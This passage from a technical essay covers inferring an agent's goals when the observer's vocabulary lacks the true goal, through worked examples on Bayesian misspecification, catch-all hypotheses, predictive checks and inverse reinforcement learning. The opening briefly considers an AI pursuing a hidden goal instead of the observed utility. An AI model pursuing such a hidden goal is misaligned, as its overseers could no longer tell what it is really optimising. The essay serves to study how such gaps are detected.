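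Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a hidden goal instead of the observed utility. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the bounds become uninformative. Suppose instead that the hidden goal is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the observed outcome is good. The minimum gap in favor of treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. To use this bound, the observer must already know how closely the hidden goal follows the observed utility.

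## Why Bayesian updating does not report a missing goal

An observer whose vocabulary cannot express the agent's real goal can become almost certain that the agent has a different goal, and more data can increase that certainty. Four facts about Bayes' theorem explain this.

1. Posterior probabilities always add up to one, whether or not the true goal is on the list, because the theorem divides each candidate's score (prior times likelihood) by the sum of all the scores.
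2. Updating depends only on how the candidates' likelihoods compare. If every candidate makes one set of data a billion times less probable than another, the factor of a billion cancels in the division, and both sets lead to the same posterior.
3. A goal with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, because its score is zero times its likelihood. Leaving a goal off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero.
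4. A candidate's posterior is therefore its probability on the assumption that the true goal is on the list. A high value means that the candidate did better than the others, and they may all be wrong.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a dirty one. If she considered both equally likely beforehand, she should now be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is dirty.

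But five positives would be very unlikely even in a dirty kitchen, so she starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen (1 to 0.00032). She could not have learned this from the figure of 99.99997%, which depends only on how the two kinds of kitchen compare.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving zero probability only to logical falsehoods, a principle he called Cromwell's rule. A fixed vocabulary breaks this rule because it gives zero probability to every goal it cannot express.

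Lindley and other statisticians argued about incomplete lists of hypotheses in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Leonard Savage gave the example of asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. The question assumes that californium has one, but as far as anyone knew, it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' theorem will still convert a thermometer reading into a probability for each melting point, without accounting for the chance that there is none. Lindley saw no difficulty in this, since all probabilities are conditional on something. E. S. Pearson answered that statisticians know this at the start, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

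### Two hundred mornings in the shade

Suppose again that the shade covers the top-left quadrant of the grid and the cell in the top-right corner. Each morning the agent picks one of these five cells at random, so it is in the top-left quadrant 80% of the time and in the top-right 20%. An observer with only the predicates A and B watches for 200 mornings and sees the agent in the top-left quadrant 160 times and in the top-right 40 times, which is exactly the expected split.

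The only serious candidates are "top-left" and "top half", and neither is the true goal. The observer has to allow for mistakes, since otherwise a single sighting in the top-right quadrant would rule out "top-left". Suppose the observer assumes that on 10% of mornings the agent mistakenly ends up in a quadrant outside its goal, with each such quadrant equally likely. On other mornings, it picks at random among the quadrants in its goal.

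The 200 sightings amount to 40 groups of five, each with four sightings in the top-left quadrant and one in the top-right. The last column of the table gives the probability of one such group, in a fixed order.

| Candidate | Slip rate | Probability of top-left | Probability of top-right | Probability of a group of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Top-left" | 10% | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.0219 |
| "Top half" | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0185 |
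| "Top-left" | 20% (best fit) | 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.0273 |
| "Top half" | 0% (best fit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0313 |

With a slip rate of 10%, each group favors "top-left" by 32 to 27. Over 40 groups, this small advantage grows to (32/27)⁴⁰, or about 894 to 1. An observer who initially considered the two goals equally likely is now 99.9% sure of "top-left".

The 10% slip rate was a guess, however. The observer might instead use whichever slip rate, up to 50%, fits each candidate best, which is 20% for "top-left" and zero for "top half". Each group then favors "top half" by about 1.144 to 1, and all 40 together favor it by about 220 to 1. The observer is then 99.5% sure of "top half".

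A more careful observer would average over the possible slip rates. If every rate up to 50% is equally probable beforehand, "top half" still wins, but only by about 15 to 1. If the observer fixes the rate instead, the result depends heavily on the value chosen. At 7%, "top half" wins by about 6,500 to 1, but at about 8.6% the two candidates tie. An assumption about how often the agent makes mistakes, which has nothing to do with its goal, can therefore determine which wrong goal the observer infers.

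A candidate that predicted the true rates of 80% and 20% would give each group a probability of 0.0819. Over the 200 sightings, its likelihood would be nearly 10²³ times that of "top-left" with a 10% slip rate. It would have become the most probable candidate even with a prior of one in a billion, but updating cannot raise a prior of zero.

### More data favors the closest candidate

Statisticians usually measure how far a candidate is from the truth by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If q(x) is the true probability of an observation x and p(x) is its probability under the candidate, the divergence is

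D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the candidate gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. For "top-left" with a slip rate of 10%, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.0333), or about 0.264. For "top half" it is about 0.298. With the best-fitting slip rates, the divergences are 0.220 for "top-left" and 0.193 for "top half".

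Each observation changes the natural logarithm of the odds between two candidates by, on average, the difference between their divergences. Here that difference is 0.298 − 0.264 = 0.034, so the total over 200 mornings is 200 × 0.034 = 6.8, the logarithm of about 900. After 2,000 mornings at the same rates it would be 68, which corresponds to odds of more than 10²⁹ to 1. Therefore, if the list is finite, the observations are independent and one candidate is closest, that candidate's posterior approaches one by the law of large numbers.

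Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace this line of research to work by Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave general conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the closest candidate, even when there are infinitely many candidates, and showed how fast it does so. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from a single source, that the prior gives enough probability to candidates near the closest one, and that the set of candidates is not too complex. Conditions like these matter when the list is infinite. Ramamoorthi and colleagues construct examples in which the prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of the closest candidate, as measured by the divergence, but the posterior still does not concentrate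 there in the usual sense.

Engineers and statisticians call the closest setting of a model's parameters the *pseudo-true* parameter. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017) write in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* that it plays the role the true parameter has when the model is correct. An estimate can therefore converge as data accumulate, with its apparent uncertainty shrinking toward zero, even though the model contains no true value.

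The candidate with the smallest divergence may not be the one a person would call nearest. "Top-left" disagrees with the shade about one cell and "top half" about three, but with the best-fitting slip rates, more sightings increasingly favor "top half". This happens because the divergence measures how well a candidate predicts the labels, and a fifth of the sightings are in the top-right quadrant, which "top-left" excludes.

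Misspecification can also be harmless. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a Bayesian fitting a curve to noisy measurements can still recover the right curve after wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed. Similarly, an observer with a wrong model of the agent's slips may still find the right goal if it is on the list. In the shade example, however, the list of goals itself is wrong.

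### When two wrong candidates are equally close

If two candidates are equally far from the truth, one might expect the posterior to stay near 50% for each. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that it usually ends up near 0% or 100%. In their simplest case, someone tosses a fair coin n times and compares two wrong models, one in which heads has a probability of 0.4 and one in which it has a probability of 0.6. If x tosses land heads, the odds in favor of the 0.4 model are

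(0.4/0.6)^(2x − n)

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each toss moves it up or down by one, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of n. The posterior stays between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of n/2. This happens in 27% of experiments with 1,000 tosses but in fewer than 1% of experiments with a million. In the others, the observer is more than 99% sure that the coin has a particular bias, and half the time that bias is toward heads.

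The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose two cells are shaded, one in each of the top quadrants, and the grammar allows only single quadrants as goals. With a slip rate of 10%, each sighting in the top-left quadrant multiplies the odds for "top-left" over "top-right" by 0.9/0.0333 = 27, and each sighting in the top-right divides them by 27. After 200 mornings, there is about a 6% chance that the two counts are equal. Otherwise they differ by at least two, and the observer favors one quadrant by at least 27² = 729 to 1.

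When one candidate is slightly closer to the truth, Bayesian updating eventually favors it, but this can take many observations. Yang and Zhu also compared models with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6 for the fair coin. The worse model, 0.6, had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in more than 1% of datasets for any number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. This did not happen when both models were biased in the same direction, such as 0.4 and 0.42.

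Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian programs for working out how species are related often give a family tree a probability close to 100%, even though different analyses can give conflicting trees this much support. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues found similar overconfidence in economics and neuroscience (*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, 2020). A well-known study of the economy had compared nine versions of a model and given one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets. In 35% of these, one version had a probability above 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

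They also proved, for a standard type of statistical model, that this is more likely when the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are complex but share little of that complexity, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. A short list of quite different goals with a low assumed slip rate has at least the first and last of these features. A dense set of overlapping candidates is safer. An observer could also resample the 200 mornings, but this would only show whether the verdict depends on chance variation in the data. In this example, most resamples would favor the same wrong goal.

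### Scores that exist only as ratios

The denominator of Bayes' theorem is the average probability of the data under the candidates, weighted by their priors. In principle, a surprisingly low value might indicate that all the candidates fit badly. Bayesian specification inference, the method for learning temporal logic formulas from demonstrations, does not provide this value because Shah and colleagues define the likelihood only as a ratio between two formulas. Multiplying every likelihood by a million would make the denominator a million times larger but leave all the ratios the same, so the ratios do not determine the denominator.

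The program also does not need to compute the sum, because Markov chain Monte Carlo compares formulas only by the ratio of their scores. Shah and colleagues use the same ratios in their later work on interactive robot training.

The template also creates a problem if the prior allows its sets of constraints, subtasks and ordered pairs to all be empty. The formula then has no requirements, so every possible demonstration satisfies it. The probabilities below are for five candidate constraints and five subtasks, using the settings that Shah and colleagues published.

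| Prior | How it orders subtasks | Can the formula be empty? | Probability of the empty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One strict sequence | No, it always contains ten ordered pairs | 0 |
| 2 | Separate sequences | Yes, if it cuts the list after every subtask | 0.2¹⁰ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | Branching trees | Yes, if every subtask starts its own tree | 0.2¹⁰ × (5/6 × 5/7 × 5/8 × 5/9) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

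The factor 0.2¹⁰ is the probability that the program leaves out all ten constraints and subtasks. Under priors 2 and 3, the empty formula is very improbable but is always a candidate, so every collection of acceptable demonstrations satisfies at least one candidate.

When the real goal is missing from the vocabulary, the empty formula usually does not become the most probable one, so it is not a reliable warning. This is because a demonstration also satisfies many formulas that do not capture the goal. For example, a host who wants the fork exactly parallel to the knife will put both on the table. "Eventually fork and eventually knife" has two parts, so by the size principle each such demonstration favors it over the empty formula by 2² to 1. After ten demonstrations, the ratio is about a million to one. The program then reports that the host wants the fork and knife on the table, which is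 correct but omits that they should be parallel.

Under prior 1, demonstrations can violate every candidate. If the order of plate and bowl doesn't matter, some people will put the plate down first and others the bowl, so every strict sequence fails on some demonstrations. The posterior still adds up to one, and it will tend to favor the more common order, much as the coin observer favors whichever side came up more often.

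Bad fit can leave the posterior unchanged even when it proves that the vocabulary is inadequate. Suppose an expert accepts one table and rejects another with the same label trace. Every formula is either true of both tables or false of both, so it gets exactly one of the two verdicts wrong. Unless the expert made a mistake, no formula can express the expert's standard. Under the simpler likelihood that Shah and colleagues tried, a formula scores 1 − ε for a correct verdict and ε for a wrong one. This pair therefore multiplies every formula's score by ε(1 − ε), a common factor that cancels when the posterior is normalized.

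A learner without probabilities can be more informative. If it must classify every demonstration correctly, it will find no formula that handles both tables and will report failure. But this requirement is impractical when sensors make errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations when up to k entries in each label trace may be wrong. For each demonstration, the formula needs to fit only one of the traces that differ from the recorded one in at most k entries.

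This tolerance makes the method better than existing ones at recovering known formulas from corrupted traces. It could also make the missing predicate in the table example look like a sensor error. With k = 1, the program can change one entry in the rejected table's trace so that the two traces differ, and then find a formula that accepts one and rejects the other.

### Adding "something else" to the list

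Savage addressed the problem of incomplete lists by adding a final hypothesis, "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony made a similar proposal in 1970. This *catch-all hypothesis* makes the list complete by definition, and with a prior above zero it satisfies Cromwell's rule.

In the exchange reprinted in *G.A. Barnard*, George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can give that probability, so there is no likelihood to put into Bayes' theorem. Lindley suggested a prior of ε for new hypotheses. Barnard replied that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

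The missing likelihood matters more than the missing prior. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all, x the probability of the data if it is true, and m the average probability of the data under the listed candidates. Then

P(something else | data) = τx / (τx + (1 − τ)m)

Take the 200 mornings with a slip rate of 10%, the two candidates "top-left" and "top half" with equal priors, and τ = 1%. The average m is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷. What the observer concludes depends almost entirely on what they assume about x:

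- If "something else" means that the agent appears in each quadrant equally often, x is 4⁻²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. The catch-all's posterior is then about 10⁻⁵⁶.
- If it means that the agent visits the four quadrants at some unknown fixed rates, with all combinations of rates equally probable, x is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The catch-all then wins by more than 10¹⁶ to 1.

The second version works well in this example, and an observer worried about missing goals could reasonably use it. But it works because it is a specific, flexible model of the labels, and it detects only what that model can describe. If the four corner cells are shaded and the agent appears in each quadrant 50 times, the data favor "anywhere" over this catch-all by nearly 500 to 1, even though the agent's real goal is still missing from the list.

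Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the catch-all open. In one version of their scheme, τ and x stay in the formulas as unknowns, so every posterior contains unknown quantities, but these cancel when two listed hypotheses are compared. The inspector can still say that a dirty kitchen is about three million times more probable than a clean one, but not how probable either is. In another version, she leaves the catch-all out of the calculation and states every probability on the condition that the truth is on the list.

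When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they separate it from the catch-all, give it a prior and use its likelihood to update on the old data. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. The inspector gets 3,125 to 1 for contaminated strips this way. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their scheme provides only conditional beliefs in order to leave room for new theories.

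*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the scheme also loses a standard guarantee, that a Bayesian whose list contains the true hypothesis will eventually make the same predictions as that hypothesis. The guarantee can fail when false hypotheses keep being added, each designed to fit the data so far. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. An observer who invents a new predicate after every surprising trajectory faces the same problem.

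Savage thought a catch-all hypothesis would be quite workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. That belief may be reasonable about a person laying a table with eight familiar objects, but the CoinRun experiments make it harder to hold about a trained agent.

### Growing suspicious of improbable data

A defender of Bayesian reasoning might reply that someone who sees an event they had given a one-in-a-billion chance should conclude that their list of hypotheses is probably incomplete and look for new ones, rather than stop at the posterior.

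People do reason this way, and they are often right to. The food inspector became suspicious because five positive tests were very improbable for either kind of kitchen. But Bayes' rule has no step for doubting her list of hypotheses or for thinking of contaminated strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce a new hypothesis as external to their model, and it would also be external to an inference program unless someone had built in a way of making it.

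Low probability alone is also a poor reason to doubt the list of goals. Suppose an agent wants to be in the top half and picks one of the two top quadrants at random each morning. After 30 mornings, the observed sequence has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, even under the correct goal. Any other sequence of top-half sightings would be equally improbable. An observer who doubted their list whenever a sequence was this improbable would abandon every goal, including the true one.

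Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a better trigger, saying that people typically introduce a new hypothesis when the data are improbable under all the current ones and more probable data seemed possible at the outset. This works for the inspector, since five negative tests would have had a probability of about 95% in a clean kitchen. It fails for the 200 mornings if the observer believes in "top half" with no slips, because under that hypothesis the observed sequence has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and no other sequence is more probable.

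The split of 160 to 40 should make the observer suspicious, since "top half" predicts about 100 of each. To notice this, they have to choose a summary of the data, here the number of sightings in each quadrant, and compare it with what the hypothesis predicts. Posterior predictive checks work this way, comparing real data with data simulated from the fitted model.

The observer also has no reason to suspect a missing goal unless some behavior fits the available goals badly. If the shade covers exactly the top-left quadrant, the quadrant explains the behavior as well as the shade does until the shade moves. A flexible model of mistakes can also hide a poor fit, because the observer can attribute the unexplained behavior to a higher slip rate.

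To make such a comparison for the formulas of Shah and colleagues, the observer would first need to add a model of how people carry out a task. The existing likelihood measures how much a given demonstration favors one formula over another, but it does not give the probability of each possible demonstration under either formula, so the program cannot use it alone to simulate the demonstrations that a formula predicts.

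## Tests that can reveal a gap in the vocabulary

An observer can test a fitted model with a posterior predictive check, which compares behavior simulated from the model with what the agent actually did. The check has four steps.

1. Draw a goal from the posterior, along with any other unknown quantity, such as the agent's slip rate.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one from that goal.
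3. Calculate a summary of the simulated data, such as the number of sightings in the top-right quadrant.
4. Repeat this many times and see where the summary of the real data falls among the simulated ones.

The check's *p-value* is the share of simulated datasets whose summary is larger than the real data's summary. A value near zero means the fitted model would almost never produce a summary that large.

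Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that such checks lie outside Bayesian updating and that good statistical practice depends on them. They compare Bayesian software to an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. The software can only choose among the candidates it is given. The statistician knows that this list is probably incomplete and so has to check the software's work by other means.

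A check does not need a rival hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew from anomalies such as Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had problems before they had relativity to replace it. Similarly, an observer can discover that "top-left" explains an agent's behavior poorly without having a predicate for shade.

The statistician Mark Schervish objected that anyone willing to consider models outside the list should add them and update over the longer list. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down every model that might be correct. In an example from their own research on American voters, their model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the data against the fitted curves, they saw a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They then gave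 each state its own slope, without calculating the probability that either model was true.

### Checking three patches of shade

The table applies a check to 200 mornings of the shade-seeking agent, for three placements of the shade.

| Where the shade is | Fitted goal | What the observer counts | Expected | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left quadrant and top-right corner | "Top-left", 10% slips | Sightings in top-right quadrant | 7 | 40 |
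| Top-left quadrant | "Top-left", no slips | Sightings in top-right quadrant | 0 | 0 |
| Four corners | "Anywhere" | Sightings in top-right quadrant | 50 | 50 |
| Four corners | "Anywhere" | Sightings in the four corner cells | 50 | 200 |

In the first row, the observer is 99.9% sure of "top-left", but that goal would produce 40 or more top-right sightings only about once in 10¹⁹ tries. If the observer had settled on "top half", that goal would also clearly fail.

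The p-value in the first row is less extreme, at about 0.001, because roughly one simulated dataset in 900 comes from "top half", which still has a small posterior probability. These datasets have about 90 top-right sightings. A graph would show the problem better because the simulated counts cluster around 7 and around 90, with none near 40. Gelman and Shalizi also prefer graphs to p-values.

The result of a check also depends on which summary of the data it uses. Suppose the observer fits the slip rate to the data and gets 20%. "Top-left" then predicts 160 sightings in the top-left quadrant, which matches the data, so a check on that count passes. A check on the bottom half fails, because the model predicts about 27 sightings there and the agent never went there. Posterior predictive checks can miss faults, partly because the model has already been fitted to the data used to test it, and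 statisticians disagree about whether they miss too many.

When the shade covers exactly the top-left quadrant, every check on the agent's position passes, even one that counts individual cells. Gelman and Shalizi note that passing a check is informative only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property *severity*, and no check on position has it until the shade moves.

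If the shade then spends 200 mornings over the bottom-right quadrant, updating will favor the diagonal goal, "top-left or bottom-right". This goal predicts equal numbers of sightings in the two quadrants, as observed. But an agent with this goal that picks between them at random would change quadrants about 200 times in 400 mornings, and this agent changed once, so the prediction fails a check on the number of changes.

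When the shade is in the four corners, the labels match the predictions of "anywhere", so only the raw cells reveal the problem. The observer can find it without the concept of shade by counting cells, because the agent never visited 12 of the 16. But the observer must have kept the raw record and thought to count cells. A motion-capture record of eight pieces of tableware isn't already divided into cells, so someone would have to decide which distances, angles or timings to examine.

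### Situational confidence

Instead of choosing a summary, an observer can estimate how consistently the agent pursues each candidate goal. Bobu and colleagues developed situational confidence for this purpose. Their program considers 19 sets of weights on three features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, where a low β means nearly random behavior. It keeps a probability for each of the 171 combinations. After a demonstration x, it multiplies each probability by

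P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

and rescales them to add up to one. Φ(x) contains the path's total for each feature, θ contains the weights, and θ·Φ(x) is the path's cost. The sum runs over 1,500 sample paths.

A very low β makes all paths almost equally probable, whatever the weights, so it works like a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood. When no set of weights explains a demonstration, probability moves to low values of β.

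Under the alarm rule, the robot finds the most probable β for each set of weights. If all of these values are below a threshold ε, the robot raises a flag. It can then ask the person for clarification or disregard the input.

The rule works only if all the weight vectors have the same length. The likelihood depends on β and θ only through their product, so weights of (0, 2, 0) with β = 5 give the same predictions as weights of (0, 1, 0) with β = 10. If the length could vary, a program could rescale θ to make β arbitrarily small or large without changing its predictions. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at 1.

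Twelve people gave demonstrations to test the method. When they tried to keep a cup away from a laptop, which was a listed feature, the program identified the goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. When participants instead tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, confidence was low for every set of weights, except where some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop.

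A single push on a moving robot arm contains less information than a full demonstration, so the researchers used a different estimate for corrections:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose someone shoves the arm sideways and it also drops 5 cm. If they were trying to lower the arm, a gentle downward push would have been enough. The shove used more force than that, so β is low.

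In an offline test, 12 more people each made a single correction, and the researchers varied which features the program's list included. The estimated β was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The researchers used these results to convert each β into a probability that the listed features explained a correction, and the robot learned less from corrections with a low probability. This calibration relied on examples in which the researchers already knew whether a feature was missing.

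In the 12-person study of corrections to a moving robot, this method brought the robot's final path significantly closer to the intended one when a feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when the feature was listed (p = 0.9991). But participants did not rate the robot significantly higher at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since detecting a misinterpreted push does not teach the robot the missing feature.

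### What the alarm misses

The alarm and the posterior predictive check can give different results. Suppose the shade covers the top-left quadrant and the top-right corner. An agent that always stays in the shade is also in the top half, so the most probable β for "top half" is as high as the program allows. The alarm stays silent, even though a posterior predictive check that counts sightings by quadrant would show that "top half" fits badly. If the shade is instead in the four corners, the most probable β for every quadrant or half is zero, so the alarm sounds. But it would also sound for an agent that picked cells at random.

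A missing goal can also be mistaken for slight noise in the demonstrations, especially when the set of candidate goals is rich, because almost any single demonstration may fit one of them. Bobu and colleagues consider this the method's most fundamental limitation, since only a large and varied set of demonstrations can then rule out every candidate. A bigger vocabulary is less likely to lack the right goal, but it can make a remaining gap harder to detect.

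A newer statistical test has a similar weakness. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the usual posterior with one designed to predict new data well. If the model is wrong, the usual posterior still concentrates on the least bad setting, while the predictive one stays spread out. In the shade example, a mixture of 60% "top-left" and 40% "top half", with no slips, would predict the quadrant counts exactly, and the spread across two goals would be the warning. In simulations the test detected wrong models, but detection was harder when the model had many parameters to estimate.

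### When optimal behavior looks like a mistake

A skilled agent can look clumsy to an observer who lacks the right features, and Haug and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their Proposition 1 applies whenever the teaching risk is above zero, meaning that some of the true reward depends on features the observer can't see. It states that truly optimal behavior is then suboptimal under every reward the observer can express. (This leaves out a reward that is the same everywhere, under which all behavior is optimal.)

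The proposition assumes that the set of achievable feature totals is a solid, bounded region with a smooth boundary. Suppose this region is a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, and the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.6. The agent does best at the point (0.8, 0.6), where the boundary is perpendicular to the weights. To an observer who sees only the first feature and assumes the agent wants more of it, the behavior looks suboptimal, because the agent reached 0.8 when 1 was possible. The behavior looks far worse if the observer assumes the agent wants less of the feature, since −1 was possible.

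The same argument applies to any smooth region. Each point on the boundary has only one perpendicular direction, and a reward can reach its maximum there only if its weights point in that direction, as the true weights do. If part of the true weights lies in the kernel, which contains the feature changes the observer can't see, no reward the observer can state has weights in that direction.

But the shortfall may be so small that ordinary clumsiness could easily hide it. On the disk, with teaching risk ρ, the shortfall is at least 1 − √(1 − ρ²). This bound is 0.2 for the observer above, whose teaching risk is 0.6, but only 0.005 when the risk is 0.1.

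A region with corners can hide the missing feature completely. Suppose the agent can set each of the two feature totals independently to any value from 0 to 1, so the region is a square. The best point is the corner (1, 1) for any positive weights. The observer sees the first feature at its maximum and concludes that the agent cares about nothing else.

Finite grids have corners of this kind. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that never choose at random. The feature totals of every other policy are weighted averages of theirs, so the region is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions. Haug and colleagues' model has finitely many states, so their smoothness assumption can hold only approximately when there are two or more features. The region can also be too thin to have an interior. If the shade covers exactly the top-left quadrant, time in the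 shade always equals time in "A and B", so the region is a line segment, and staying in the shade is optimal for both goals.

On the disk, the agent had to give up some of the visible feature to get more of the hidden one, but on the square it gave up nothing. This suggests that a goal missing from the vocabulary shows up as poor performance when pursuing it requires the agent to give up something the observer can measure.

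### Missing feature, clumsy agent or wrong model

Even when a model clearly fails to fit behavior, the cause may be poor choices rather than a missing feature. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure (25% of the total) and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, treatment B may appear better under standard inverse reinforcement learning, and the doctors may appear to choose badly 25% of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors being right every time and the records being incomplete. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more.

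One test assumes that doctors made good decisions and calculates how much hidden information would make their recorded decisions look optimal. It first finds the single reward function that best explains all the decisions. It then freezes this function and adjusts the reward separately for each patient's record, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

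In a simple navigation task, one hidden yes-or-no fact determined whether the agent turned left or right, and the average size was 1.2. With two independent hidden facts it was 2.7. The researchers also used a cancer simulator and real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care:

| Setting | What the program could see | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after | Size of adjustment |
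|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Three features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size fell when the program had features that mattered to the decisions and barely changed when it had weak predictors. The adjustments were also largest in the situations where the shared reward predicted badly, so an investigator can use them to decide where to look, but not to identify what is missing. The 5.63 that remains in intensive care could come from information the doctors had at the bedside, from disagreement among them, or from their mistakes. The method attributes all of it to missing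 information because it assumes that the doctors chose well.

Behavior can also fit badly when the right feature is on the list. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table. Their feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the path that scored best lowered the cup to the tabletop immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural. A single demonstration could leave the program unsure of the goal, though all 12 together identified it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence doesn't show whether the list of goals is incomplete or the model of how people act on their goals is wrong.

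In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity is very general. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. For example, an agent that sits in the shade every day might love shade and plan well, or hate shade and always choose the worst option.

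Preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity about what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. They argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Reversing both the planner and the reward also produces an explanation about as simple as the original. These arguments depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how the agent plans or what it wants, and that behavior alone cannot supply them.

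In practice, observers make such assumptions, so it matters how wrong these can be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied three standard models of how rewards produce behavior. If an observer assumes a perfectly optimal agent, no departure from this assumption is safe. The model with β, which Bobu and colleagues use, tolerates more error. An observer who uses it with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. The observer can also use it to identify the optimal policies for any agent that sometimes tries every action but takes the best ones most often.

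All three models require correct assumptions about how the world responds to actions and how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose a cell worth 1 is right beside the agent, and a cell worth 2 is five steps further away. If each step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, the far cell's discounted value is only 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66, so the agent chooses the near one. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the far cell is worth less than 1/0.9⁵ = 1.69. The observer might then look for a drawback of the far cell that the vocabulary leaves out, even though the vocabulary is complete and only the assumed discount factor is wrong.

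These results require the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the error and found that even very mild misspecification of the model can make the inferred reward very wrong.

### Changing the conditions

The raw record can sometimes help distinguish a goal missing from the vocabulary from clumsiness. When the shade covers the top-left quadrant and the top-right corner, all 40 top-right sightings are in the same cell. Random slips would have spread over the quadrant's four cells, and the chance of all 40 landing in one cell is less than one in 10²³. However, the agent might tend to drift into that corner when it slips.

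Moving the shaded corner cell would separate these explanations, because an agent acting from habit would keep going to the old corner, while an agent that likes shade would go to the new shaded cell. One could still invent a planner that makes the agent "slip" to wherever the shade is. This planner would contain the shade goal under another name. Most people would reject it for that reason, but doing so would rely on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behavior cannot supply.

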